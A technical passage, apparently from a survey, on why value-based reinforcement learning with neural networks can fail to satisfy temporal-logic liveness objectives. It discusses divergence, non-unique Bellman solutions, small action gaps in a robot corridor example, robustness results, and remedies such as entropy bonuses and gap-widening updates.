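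The first step depends on counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state. The algorithm uses these counts to calculate margins of error and to decide when it has tried an action often enough to rule out an unseen exit. Both calculations assume that every try of the same action in the same state draws from the same distribution. An ordinary value network keeps no such counts, and with continuous states it may never see the same state twice. Its states also share parameters, so an update for one corridor cell can invalidate a margin of error calculated for another. Approximate counts over groups of similar states would need an extra assumption about how much transition probabilities can differ within a group. Palasamudram and colleagues leave open how to extend their method to learners that do not build an explicit model of the environment.

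## Whether training a network reaches the right values

Because states share parameters in a neural network, correcting one state's value estimate changes others, and in some cases the errors grow without limit. Liveness properties make convergence even harder because their rewards need discount factors close to 1, or equal to 1 outside accepting states, and discounting normally makes errors shrink.

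### Updates that change many estimates

Suppose a network with parameters θ computes $Q_\theta(s,a)$. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, Q-learning changes the parameters as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right]\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$$

The bracket is the same as in the rule for tables. The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction to move the parameters to raise the estimate for $(s,a)$. For a small step, the estimate for any other pair changes by α times the bracket times the inner product of the two pairs' gradients. This inner product is 0 in a table, but in a network it is usually nonzero and tends to be large when the network treats the two pairs as similar.

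That helps when the situations are alike, as with two neighbouring corridor cells. But if the robot's camera images of the place where it gets stuck resemble those of part of the patrol loop, every update that raises the value of the loop also raises the value of being stuck.

### Contraction and projection

One round of exact updates replaces a table $Q$ by a table $TQ$, where

$$(TQ)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

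The true values $Q^*$ satisfy $Q^* = TQ^*$, the Bellman equation. With γ below 1, this update is a contraction, because taking the highest value in each next state and averaging cannot increase the largest difference between two tables $Q$ and $Q'$, and γ then shrinks it:

$$\|TQ - TQ'\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|Q - Q'\|_\infty,$$

where the bars stand for the largest difference in any cell. Setting $Q' = Q^*$ shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Q-learning sees one random next state instead of the average, but shrinking step sizes remove the noise.

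A network cannot represent every table, so training searches for the representable function closest to $TQ$, usually the one with the smallest squared error averaged over the training data. For a linear approximator, this step is a projection, which never increases distances measured by average squared error but can increase the largest error. The update $T$ reduces the largest error but can increase the average squared error. Alternating the two steps therefore need not shrink either measure.

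*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) demonstrates the problem with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is 0, and γ is 0.99. Both true values are therefore 0. Suppose the approximator has one parameter θ and computes $V(1) = \theta$ and $V(2) = 2\theta$, so θ = 0 is exactly right. Starting from θ = 1 and weighting both states equally, one round goes like this:

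| Stage | V(1) | V(2) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| After the exact update | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| After the projection | 1.188 | 2.376 | 2.376 |

Every further round multiplies θ by 1.188 again, and after 50 rounds it is about 5,500.

The estimates can still diverge if θ is updated after each transition. An update from state 1 raises θ by 0.98αθ, while an update from state 2 lowers it by 0.04αθ, so θ grows on average if more than about 4% of the updates start in state 1. An agent that follows the transitions without restarting spends a single step in state 1, and its estimates approach 0. If it restarts every ten steps, a tenth of its updates start in state 1 and the estimates diverge.

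State 2 is like the robot's stuck state, with no reward and no way out. Only the factor 1 − γ lowers its estimate. With γ = 0.99999, training diverges even if only one update in 25,000 is made from state 1. With γ = 1, updates from state 2 have no effect.

### Bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation

Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, gave the best-known example of such divergence. It has six states, five of which lead to the sixth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that a linear approximator diverges when it is trained equally often on all six. Baird's approximator has seven parameters and can represent any values for the six states, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

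The survey attributes the instability to three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the "deadly triad":

- Bootstrapping: the learner updates its estimates towards targets that contain its own estimates.
- Off-policy learning: the training data come from different behaviour than the policy whose values the learner is estimating.
- Function approximation: states share parameters.

The survey's claim that any two of these are safe together is a little too simple, because Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges even with on-policy data. The survey's example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used bootstrapping and a network but learned from games played by its current policy.

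Deep Q-learning uses all three ingredients. It normally adds a replay buffer, which stores past transitions for reuse, and a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets and is updated only occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that these two additions stabilise training, but that the guarantees for exact tables do not automatically carry over to deep Q-learning. A target network alone would not fix the two-state example, because the rounds in the table above are what happens when the learner fits θ fully to targets from an old copy before replacing the copy.

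*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of linear Q-learning that is provably stable because it combines a target network with truncation (capping the estimates). The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for accuracy ε, but the guarantee allows an additional approximation error, which can be large. In the two-state example with values capped at 1, θ settles at 0.594, and the learner then permanently gives the inescapable state the highest possible value, 1, although its true value is 0.

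### What researchers have proved

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that linear approximation does converge when the learner evaluates a fixed policy and samples states as often as that policy visits them in the long run. In that case, moving one step ahead leaves the distribution of states unchanged. The update therefore shrinks the average squared error by a factor of γ, and the projection does not increase it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the final error is at most

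$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

times the smallest error that the approximator could achieve. This factor is about 7 for γ = 0.99 and 224 for γ = 0.99999, and there is no bound for γ = 1.

The theorem fits the robot at the junction poorly. In the long run the robot is either on the loop or stuck, so the junction and the corridor get no weight. Learning about them requires restarts, which change the distribution. If each step ends the episode with probability $p$, the same argument still works when $p < 1-\gamma^2$, which means episodes must average more than 50 steps for γ = 0.99 and more than 50,000 for γ = 0.99999. Bozkurt and colleagues used 100-step episodes with γ = 0.99999, but they used a table, and this condition doesn't apply to tables.

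The theorem also does not cover learning a better policy. Gordon observed in 1996 that SARSA, which bootstraps from the action the agent takes next, can oscillate forever with linear approximation. This happens because each change in the estimates changes the policy and therefore the data.

Stronger results exist for linear MDPs. In these, a known list of $d$ features φ(s,a) determines the transition probabilities through unknown weights μ:

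$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle$$

If rewards are linear in the features too, an exact update of any function is also linear in them, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that assuming only linear action values would not be enough for their algorithms, because exploration takes the learner's functions outside the linear class. Adding a deterministic automaton preserves the linear structure if each automaton state gets its own copy of the features, which multiplies $d$ by the number of automaton states.

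But these results are for episodes of a fixed length $H$. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret of one leading algorithm is at most

$$\frac{d^2H^3}{\Delta_{\min}} + d^6H^5,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive difference in value between the best action and another. They also show that no algorithm can avoid the cubic dependence on $H$, so doubling the episode length multiplies the unavoidable regret by about eight. A liveness property has no such $H$ unless somebody adds a deadline.

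*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) belongs to the same line of work as a 2019 proof that neural temporal-difference learning converges to global optima and a 2023 analysis of deep Q-networks. The 2019 proof relies on very wide networks, which behave almost like linear approximators because their gradients barely change during training. None of this work provides a guarantee for temporal logic. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls guarantees for learning LTL objectives in continuous state and action spaces an open problem.

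### Discount factors close to 1

Even if a network fits every target almost perfectly, a discount factor close to 1 amplifies what error remains. Suppose each round of fitting is wrong by at most $e$ in any state. The largest error after the round is then at most γ times the previous one plus $e$, so in the long run it is at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. For $e$ = 0.001:

| γ | Rounds to shrink the initial error a hundredfold | Upper limit on the final error |
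|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 460 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | about 4,600 | 1 |
| 0.99999 | about 460,000 | 100 |

If the values approximate probabilities, an error limit of 1 or more is uninformative. The actual error may be much smaller, since the calculation assumes the fitting errors always add up in the worst way. But this standard argument gives the loosest limits for the schemes that rank policies correctly for liveness.

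### When any constant solves the equation

Eventual discounting sets the discount factor outside accepting states to exactly 1, and several versions of the two-discount scheme allow this too. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that the Bellman equation can then have many solutions, so learners face the same problem as a model checker at the stuck state.

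Their example has three states. From the start $s_1$, action A leads to the accepting state $s_2$ and action B to the rejecting state $s_3$. The agent can never leave either of these. With the two-discount reward and γ = 1, the equations are

$$V(s_2) = 1-\gamma_B + \gamma_B V(s_2), \qquad V(s_3) = V(s_3).$$

The first equation has only one solution, $V(s_2) = 1$. Any constant $c$ solves the second equation, although the true value is 0. If the learner converges to $c = 2$, it assigns action B the higher value, even though B satisfies the formula with probability 0.

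Capping values at 1 would rule out $c = 2$, but wrong values can still solve the equations when the best action can fail. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, consider a state where the agent can stay put or take an action that leads to the goal with probability one half and to a dead end otherwise. Any value of at least one half for staying put solves the equations. With a value of 0.8, for example, the agent would stay put and never reach the goal.

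Xuan and colleagues proved that for γ = 1, the true values are the only solution of the Bellman equation once all states in rejecting components have the value 0. A rejecting component is a set of states that contains no accepting state and that a run never leaves under the given policy.

### Repairs for tables

Starting the table at 0 is enough if the policy is fixed and the transition probabilities are known. In a rejecting component, each update then averages zeros and returns zero. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, proved that the other estimates converge as well. A single round may not reduce the largest error, but $n+1$ rounds multiply it by at most

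$$1 - (1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of non-accepting states outside rejecting components and ε is the smallest positive transition probability. Discounting happens only at accepting states, but its effect spreads to every state from which the agent can reach them.

At the junction, $n$ is 30. If the policy takes the corridor, every relevant transition is certain, so with $\gamma_B$ = 0.99 the error shrinks by at least 1% every 31 rounds. If it takes the shortcut, ε is 0.1 and the guaranteed reduction over the same period is one part in $10^{32}$. In both cases, the error on the ten-cell loop actually shrinks by 1% every ten rounds, so the bound can be extremely pessimistic.

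The proof does not cover Q-learning, because a change of policy can create new rejecting components. For example, a corridor cell has value 1 while the policy advances. If the policy switches to waiting, the cell becomes a rejecting component, but its value stays at 1.

Noise can cause the same problem even when every estimate starts at 0. Take the choice between staying put and gambling, with a step size of 1/n for the n-th update of each action:

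1. The first gamble succeeds with probability one half, and its estimate becomes 1.
2. The agent then tries staying put for the first time, and copies the 1 into that action's estimate.
3. Further gambles bring the estimate for gambling down towards one half.
4. The estimate for staying put never falls, because its target is the larger of the two estimates.

The learner ends up preferring to stay put, which never reaches the goal.

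*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) excludes this case by assuming that the agent eventually reaches a terminal state whatever it does. It fixes the values of terminal states at 1 for goals and 0 for the rest. Undiscounted Q-learning then converges with probability 1. The proof uses the expected time until termination in place of the discount factor. In outline, it divides the error in each state by the longest expected time to termination from that state. Each step uses up one unit of that time, so an exact update shrinks the largest ratio.

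In a 20-cell corridor where the robot cannot wait, the longest time is 21 steps, and each round multiplies the largest ratio by at most 20/21. If the robot can wait, the assumption fails. Merging each end component into a single state makes the assumption hold again, but the learner must first know which transitions are possible.

The 2026 method by Xuan and Wang instead identifies the states whose value is zero. For each policy, it first estimates the discounted value of reaching the goal from each state, which is positive exactly when the policy can reach the goal from there. It fixes the value at 0 for states whose estimates fall below a threshold, computes undiscounted values for the rest, and changes an action only if another is strictly better. The proof requires the threshold to be below the smallest positive discounted value, and the action values to be exact when the method chooses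 actions.

The method was tested on a grid world with 60 product states. With γ = 0.95, the best policy had a true success probability of 0.780 but a discounted value of only 0.017, while a policy with a true success probability of 0.675 had a discounted value of 0.404. After seven improvements, the method found a policy with a success probability of 0.780. However, its threshold of 0.001 would wrongly fix the value at 0 for any state that needs 135 or more steps to reach the goal. The method also covers only co-safe formulas, such as "eventually reach A and then B", so it does not apply directly to GF station.

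### Whether a network can keep the zeros

There seems to be no proof that a neural network can preserve these zeros in rejecting components it has not identified, and there are good reasons to doubt that it will. Setting the network's last layer to 0 makes every estimate start at 0, but the first rewarded update can make the estimates nonzero.

Suppose a linear approximator uses features of length 1, and the features of the station and the stuck state have an inner product of 0.2. Once updates at the station have raised its value from 0 to 1, the stuck state has a value of 0.2. With γ = 1, visiting the stuck state does not correct this, because the target equals the current estimate. In a larger rejecting component, updates can bring the states' values closer together, but they do not determine what the common value is. Baird's remedy, which minimises the squared difference between the two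 sides of the Bellman equation, does not help either, because that difference is already 0.

A γ slightly below 1 restores only a weak correction. With α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 700 updates in the stuck state at γ = 0.99 and about 700,000 at γ = 0.99999. Meanwhile, updates in other states may raise the estimate again.

Changing the output function solves only part of the problem. A sigmoid keeps values between 0 and 1 but never outputs exactly 0. A rectified linear output can be exactly 0 over a whole region, but its gradient there is also 0, so the network may fail to learn that a state in the region is good.

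The program can set some values to 0 without learning them. If the robot enters a forbidden room, the automaton moves to a dead state, and the program can return 0 for every pair containing that state. But the automaton for GF station has no dead state. It is in $q_0$ both when the robot is stuck and when a successful robot is between visits to the station, so telling the two apart requires knowledge of the environment. The thresholding method would need a network whose error is smaller than the discounted value of the most distant good state, which is about 0.00003 for a 200-cell corridor and γ = 0.95.

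Another option is to stop bootstrapping and learn from the rewards that follow. The stuck state then correctly gets 0. Voloshin and colleagues define such a sum of future rewards for their policy-gradient version, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly. But the sum stops when the episode ends after $T$ steps, which introduces a deadline. If $T$ is 20, the robot never leaves the corridor during an episode and receives no reward.

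### Sparse rewards and relabelled experience

Rewards at accepting states are often rare, so the learner depends heavily on its own estimates. Until the agent first reaches an accepting state, every observed reward is 0. With γ = 1, any network that outputs the same value everywhere then fits the data perfectly. Chang and Bansal speed up their tabular learner by replaying each episode backwards, so that one success can update the whole path to the goal in a single pass. The first update of each cell overwrites its old estimate, but a network cannot overwrite one estimate without affecting others.

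Voloshin and colleagues deal with sparse rewards by relabelling experience. They apply the idea behind QRM to LDBAs, storing and replaying a version of each real transition for every automaton state. If the robot at the crossroads turns left while its automaton is in "A next", the buffer also stores that left turn with the automaton in "B next". The relabelled transitions are correct because the automaton does not affect how the robot moves.

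Relabelling leaves the correct values in a table unchanged and affects only how often each cell is updated. In a network, these frequencies also determine how heavily training weights each error, and in the two-state example they determine whether the estimates converge. Relabelling can also generate pairs of environment and automaton state that never occur. At the junction, only 32 of the 64 pairs are possible, but the method stores transitions from all 64 once the robot has visited every state.

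The evidence for relabelling is experimental. Voloshin and colleagues compared learning with and without it, and relabelling clearly improved the learning curves in every environment except a driving simulator. They judged the final behaviour by eye, and say that computing a learned policy's satisfaction probability outside finite environments is an open problem. Their experiments show that relabelling can speed up learning, but do not test whether it makes the network's values more or less accurate.

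## How a small value error can defeat a liveness property

Suppose training has brought a network's estimate of every action value to within a small ε of its true value. The agent then acts greedily, taking the action with the highest estimate in each state. A small ε limits how much discounted reward the agent can lose this way, but it does not similarly limit how far the probability of satisfying a liveness property can fall. In the robot's corridor, an error of one part in two thousand can reduce that probability from 1 to 0.

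### The action gap in the corridor

Take a robot in the corridor, d steps from the station, and let V be the value of arriving there. With a constant discount factor γ, advancing is worth $\gamma^d V$. If the robot waits for one step, it is still in the same cell, so waiting is worth γ times the value of that cell, or $\gamma^{d+1}V$. The action gap is the difference between the two:

$$\gamma^d V - \gamma^{d+1} V = \gamma^d(1-\gamma)V.$$

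With γ = 0.999, d = 10 and V = 1, advancing is worth 0.99004 and waiting 0.98905, so the gap is about 0.001. Now suppose the network underestimates advancing by 0.0005 and overestimates waiting by 0.0005. Its estimates are then 0.98954 for advancing and 0.98955 for waiting, so the robot waits. At the next step it is in the same cell with the same estimates, so it waits again, and it never reaches the station. (This is a worked calculation, not an experimental result.)

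The gap is small because the action value of waiting is the value of waiting once and acting optimally afterwards. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Increasing the Action Gap* that no policy with a fixed choice for each state behaves this way. A robot that always waits in this cell has a true value of 0.

Only the difference between the two errors matters, so the robot still advances if the network overestimates both actions by 0.1. Actions in the same state share most of a network's parameters, so their errors are often similar and the example is somewhat pessimistic. But the gaps between action values in trained networks can also be very small. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) cites measurements of an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest, whose action values averaged 15 and action gaps averaged 0.04. At that average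 gap, opposite errors that are each little more than 0.1% of the average value would change the agent's choice.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) notes that even errors with an average of zero make action selection unstable when the gap is small. A corridor makes this worse because the robot stops if the estimates favour waiting in even one cell. Suppose the error in the difference between the two estimates is independent across cells and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the gap. The estimates then have a 16% chance of favouring waiting in any given cell, and a 97% chance of doing so in at least one cell of a 20-cell corridor.

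This may go unnoticed during training, because the robot's value estimates keep changing and it takes some random actions, so it eventually moves on. Once the network is frozen and exploration is switched off, the robot chooses the same wrong action every time it is in that cell.

*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* uses the fact that an error of size Λ can change the greedy action only in states whose gap is at most 2Λ. It then assumes that such states make up a small share of the agent's stored experience. That assumption is sensible for bounding an average loss, but a liveness property can fail because of a wrong greedy action in one corridor cell, however small that cell's share of the experience.

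### The bound on the loss from greedy choices

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that if every estimated action value is within ε of the true one, the greedy policy loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

of discounted value in any state. To see why, take the state with the largest loss, L. The greedy action looks at least as good as the best one, so its true value is at most 2ε lower. From the next state on, the policy loses at most L again, discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives the bound.

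The corridor attains this bound exactly. Let ε be half the action gap, so that $2\epsilon = \gamma^d(1-\gamma)V$. The two estimates can then be equal, and the robot may wait forever. It loses the whole value of the cell, which is

$$\gamma^d V = \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each wait lowers the robot's expected return by 2ε, the action gap, and leaves it in the state where it makes the same mistake. In an example by Bellemare and colleagues, the wrong action leads back to the same state only half the time, so repeating it lowers the expected return by less than twice the gap. Because waiting always leaves the robot in the same state, waiting forever at γ = 0.999 lowers the expected return by 1,000 times the gap.

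If the network estimates the values of states instead of actions, the bound is $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the corridor attains it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates that this is 198 times the error at γ = 0.99, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". But if values lie between 0 and 1, the bound at that γ guarantees nothing once the error exceeds about 0.005.

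Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted value need not mean near success, because with a low enough discount factor, a policy that never reaches the goal can have almost the same value as one that goes straight there. For example, if γ = 0.9 and a goal worth 1 is 100 steps away, the two values differ by less than 0.00003.

The action gap is therefore small when γ is low, because of the factor $\gamma^d$, and when γ is close to 1, because of the factor 1 − γ. Among constant discount factors, γ = d/(d+1) gives the largest gap, roughly 0.37V/(d+1). If V = 1, this is 0.035 for a station 10 steps away and 0.0018 for one 200 steps away.

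Computing ε directly requires knowing the true values. Singh and Yee mention a substitute, the largest difference δ between the two sides of the Bellman equation, which satisfies ε ≤ δ/(1−γ). Using this bound to confirm that the errors are below 0.0005 at γ = 0.999 requires showing that the difference is below 0.0000005 in every state.

### Ties in a perfect table

Some reward schemes, including eventual discounting by Voloshin and colleagues and the earlier rule by Hahn and colleagues, discount only at accepting visits. Waiting and advancing then have the same value, so the action gap is exactly 0 at every distance.

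Even a table with no errors can therefore leave the robot waiting forever, unless the program breaks ties so that the robot keeps moving. This does not contradict the theorems about these schemes, because they concern policies with the highest value, and a policy that waits forever has value 0. Any policy that is greedy for the true action values is optimal when every discount factor is below 1, but this can fail when some steps are undiscounted.

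A neural network almost never assigns two actions exactly equal values, so its errors determine which action the robot takes. If the errors are independent across cells and equally likely to favour either action, the robot gets through 20 cells with probability about one in a million.

In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train one agent to follow many different formulas. They object to eventual discounting for a related reason: it gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches the goal, however slowly. They discount every step instead, and accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability.

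### The conflict over the discount factor

With a constant discount factor, the robot at the junction takes the safe corridor only if γ is above about 0.9947. Raising γ further strengthens its preference for the corridor over the shortcut, but also weakens its preference for advancing over waiting. The table assumes that arriving on the patrol loop is worth 1:

| γ | Corridor's lead over the shortcut | Advancing's lead over waiting in the first corridor cell | Errors that cannot change either choice |
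|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.081 | 0.0082 | none; the shortcut is already preferred |
| 0.995 | 0.0046 | 0.0045 | below about 0.0023 |
| 0.999 | 0.080 | 0.00098 | below about 0.0005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.098 | 0.0001 | below about 0.00005 |
| 0.99999 | 0.0998 | 0.00001 | below about 0.000005 |

The best compromise is γ ≈ 0.995, where the two leads are about equal. A designer who doesn't know the length of the corridor or the risk of the shortcut can't aim for this value, and will probably choose a γ much closer to 1 to be safe. The network then has to be correspondingly more accurate.

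Longer corridors and safer shortcuts further reduce the margin between advancing and waiting. If the corridor has n cells and the shortcut fails with probability r, the agent chooses the right route only if 1 − γ is below roughly r/n. The margin is at most 1 − γ, so it must also be below roughly r/n. With 200 cells and a shortcut that fails one time in a thousand, the margin is at most about 0.000005.

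### Robust specifications and robust reductions

Alur and colleagues studied a more general version of this problem. They distinguished the robustness of a specification (the objective itself) from the robustness of a reduction (a conversion of one learning task into another).

Two MDPs are δ-close if they have the same states, actions and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than δ. A specification is robust if for every MDP and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in a δ-close MDP is within ε of optimal in the original. An accurate enough model of the environment then lets us find a good policy. A reduction is robust if for every task and every ε > 0 there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of optimal for the new task is within ε of optimal for the original.

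Discounted reward is a robust specification, but safety is not robust. In the counterexample, one action keeps the agent in a safe state and the other leads to a violation. If the probabilities change by δ, staying fails with probability δ at every step, so an agent that always stays eventually fails with probability 1. The other action now has probability δ of leading to permanent safety, so the best policy takes it immediately. In the original MDP, that policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.

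The same holds for reachability. Suppose a robot can either push at a locked door forever or take a side route that always reaches the station, so the side route is the only good choice. If each push instead opens the door with probability δ and the side route fails with probability δ, pushing forever is optimal because it succeeds with probability 1. When the door is really locked, pushing forever succeeds with probability 0.

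Alur and colleagues then prove that no robust reduction exists from safety to discounted reward, provided that each step of the new task uses at most one step of the real environment. The argument is by contradiction:

1. A reduction does not know the transition probabilities, so it treats the original MDP and its δ-close neighbour identically. The two new MDPs have the same reward and are also δ-close.
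2. Discounted reward is robust. For small enough δ, a policy that is optimal for the neighbour's new task is therefore within ε′ of optimal for the original's new task.
3. If the reduction were robust, this policy would be optimal for the formula in the neighbour and within ε of optimal for the formula in the original.
4. No policy is both, as the counterexample shows.

The paper states that the result also covers reachability, and the locked-door example supplies the two MDPs the argument needs. The proof also works when each step of the new task takes any fixed number of real steps. Whether a reduction with no such limit could be robust is an open problem, and simulating the new task under such a reduction might take unboundedly long.

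The theorem does not apply to the average-reward translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, because average reward is not a robust specification either. But the robot is still vulnerable to value errors under that translation. One wait does not change a long-run average, so waiting and advancing again have the same value.

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so some ε′ is small enough to exclude all the bad ones, even if no network could achieve it. The corridor alone is therefore not a counterexample to robustness for deterministic policies. With randomised policies, there may be no such ε′. Suppose the robot on the patrol loop cuts the corner with probability x on each lap and risks falling down the stairwell each time it does. As x approaches 0, so does the loss in discounted reward. But for every positive x the robot is certain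 to fall eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

### What random actions preserve

Randomness can also remove the problem for recurrence properties such as GF station. Suppose the robot is in a finite set of product states that no action leads out of, and that it can reach the station from each of them by some sequence of actions. Then, under any fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability, the robot visits the station infinitely often with probability 1, regardless of value errors.

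The proof is the earlier argument that satisfaction with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, with one change. If p is the smallest positive transition probability and x the smallest probability that the policy gives to any action, the robot follows a route of at most n steps to the station with probability at least $(xp)^n$ instead of $p^n$. The chance of missing the station in k successive blocks of n steps is therefore at most

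$$\left(1-(xp)^n\right)^k,$$

which tends to 0. After each visit the same argument applies again. The value estimates don't appear anywhere in the calculation, so the network could even rank the actions in exactly the wrong order.

This contrasts with what is known about discounted reward. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a bound on the value an agent loses by acting at random with probability η at each step:

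$$\frac{\eta\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-\eta)\right)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.999, the bound allows a loss of 91% of the largest possible value, although the robot still satisfies GF station with probability 1.

The robot may be very slow, though. Suppose it acts at random 1% of the time, choosing "advance" or "wait" with equal probability, and the network wrongly assigns waiting the higher value in all 20 corridor cells. The robot then needs 4,000 steps on average instead of 20. If the robot can also step back, there is a wall behind the first cell, and the network assigns stepping back the highest value in every cell, the average exceeds $10^{49}$ steps. The satisfaction probability is 1 in both cases.

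The randomness also has to last. If the probability of advancing in a cell falls as 1/t² with the time t spent there, the robot may stay in that cell forever. Many training schedules reduce exploration towards 0, and removing it entirely brings back the original problem.

### Where random actions do harm

Swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there (FG up) is a persistence property, and here the same proof can show that the agent fails. If from every state some sequence of actions makes the pendulum fall, then a policy that gives every action a positive probability will make it fall infinitely often with probability 1, which satisfies GF not-up, the negation of FG up.

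*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* gives a result for absolute liveness properties, which include F a, GF a and FG a. A run that satisfies such a property still satisfies it when any finite history is added to its start. If the agent can get from any state to any other, and some policy satisfies the property with positive probability, then some policy satisfies it with probability 1. Random actions are enough for F a and GF a, but for FG a the agent generally has to stop taking certain actions altogether.

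Safety properties have the same difficulty. A robot that repeatedly passes a pit will eventually step into it by chance, so indiscriminate randomness does not help satisfy a formula that combines recurrence with safety, such as GF station ∧ G ¬pit. In the product, stepping into the pit leads to a dead automaton state, which is a trap. An LDBA can introduce traps even if the environment has none, because a jump at the wrong moment can lead to a dead state.

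At the junction, a robot that acts at random 1% of the time and otherwise chooses the corridor satisfies the formula with probability 0.9995. If a value error makes it prefer the shortcut, the probability falls to 0.9005, because the robot can get stuck and later random actions cannot free it.

Randomising among actions is therefore safe for recurrence only if none of them can lead out of a good component. Identifying such actions requires knowing which transitions are possible, and value estimates do not provide this information.

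### Updates that widen the gap

Several researchers have changed the learning rule to widen the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Bellemare and colleagues propose a "consistent" update. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the update computes that action's value as if the agent will repeat it instead of switching to the best one. In the corridor, the value of waiting then satisfies Q = γQ, so it is 0. The action gap rises from $\gamma^d(1-\gamma)V$ to $\gamma^d V$, a thousandfold increase at γ = 0.999.

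This fixes the example of the waiting robot but not close variants. A robot that steps back and then forward returns to its cell after two steps, but the rule checks only the next step. When positions vary continuously, a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Bellemare and colleagues therefore group nearby states or use a more general update called advantage learning. In each round, this update subtracts a fraction α of the current gap from the value of every inferior action. In the corridor, this multiplies the gap by 1/(1−α), so α = 0.9 makes it ten times as large.

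They prove that these updates still lead to an optimal policy if the learner represents action values exactly and both α and the discount factor are below 1. The proof does not cover networks. Two further limits follow from the arithmetic. If waiting and advancing tie, the gap is 0, and multiplying it by ten leaves it at 0. Advantage learning can average out errors that vary from round to round, but if the network overestimates the target for waiting by the same amount in every round, the method multiplies that error by 1/(1−α), just as it multiplies the gap.

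The experimental evidence is encouraging. Bellemare and colleagues simulated a bicycle that has to reach a goal 1 km away, with a hundred decisions per second and usually at least 50,000 steps in a successful run. They stored values on a coarse grid and interpolated between grid points. With the ordinary update, the early policies "circle the goal forever", while the consistent update quickly produced policies that reached it. With neural networks on 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the ordinary update on 37 games and lower on one, although game scores do not measure satisfaction probability.

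According to *A General Family of Robust Stochastic Operators for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), widening the gap by a fixed increase can change which policy comes out best if the increase is too large. The paper proposes random increases instead, which preserve the optimal policies with probability 1. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* changes the network instead, adding an output layer that gives all actions in a state a shared component and leaves more of the network's capacity for the differences between them. This widened the gap relative to the size of the values in a large majority of 57 Atari games.

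### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several actions. With a bonus of τ times the entropy, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q includes future bonuses. Every action then has a positive probability, as the recurrence argument requires. Small errors in Q also change the policy only slightly. With τ = 0.01, errors of 0.0005 change the odds between two actions by at most about 10%, whereas the same errors can reverse a greedy choice.

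However, the bonus also rewards the robot for staying where it has a choice. The robot has no choices on the patrol loop, so it gets no bonus there. With γ = 0.999, τ = 0.01 and a loop value of 1, the best policy advances from the last corridor cell with only about 10% probability per step. It still reaches the loop with probability 1, but it spends about ten steps in that cell instead of one. The bonus harms safety and persistence properties in the same way as any other randomness.

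*Robust Iterative Value Conversion* (2024), a method for robots with low-power chips, combines an entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from an earlier policy. This widens the gap in value between the best action and the rest, which makes the choice of action less sensitive to approximation errors. The wider gap also reduces the randomness that the bonus introduces, so the bonus and the penalty partly offset each other in their effect on recurrence.

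### Rewards for progress

One could also reward the robot for getting closer to the station. The usual way to do this without changing the optimal policy is to assign each state a potential Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. Camacho and colleagues computed such rewards from reward machines. But adding them lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the action gap does not change.

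It may still help indirectly. If Φ is close to the true value of each state, the network only has to learn small corrections, so its errors may be smaller too. But knowing such a Φ would mean already knowing most of the solution.

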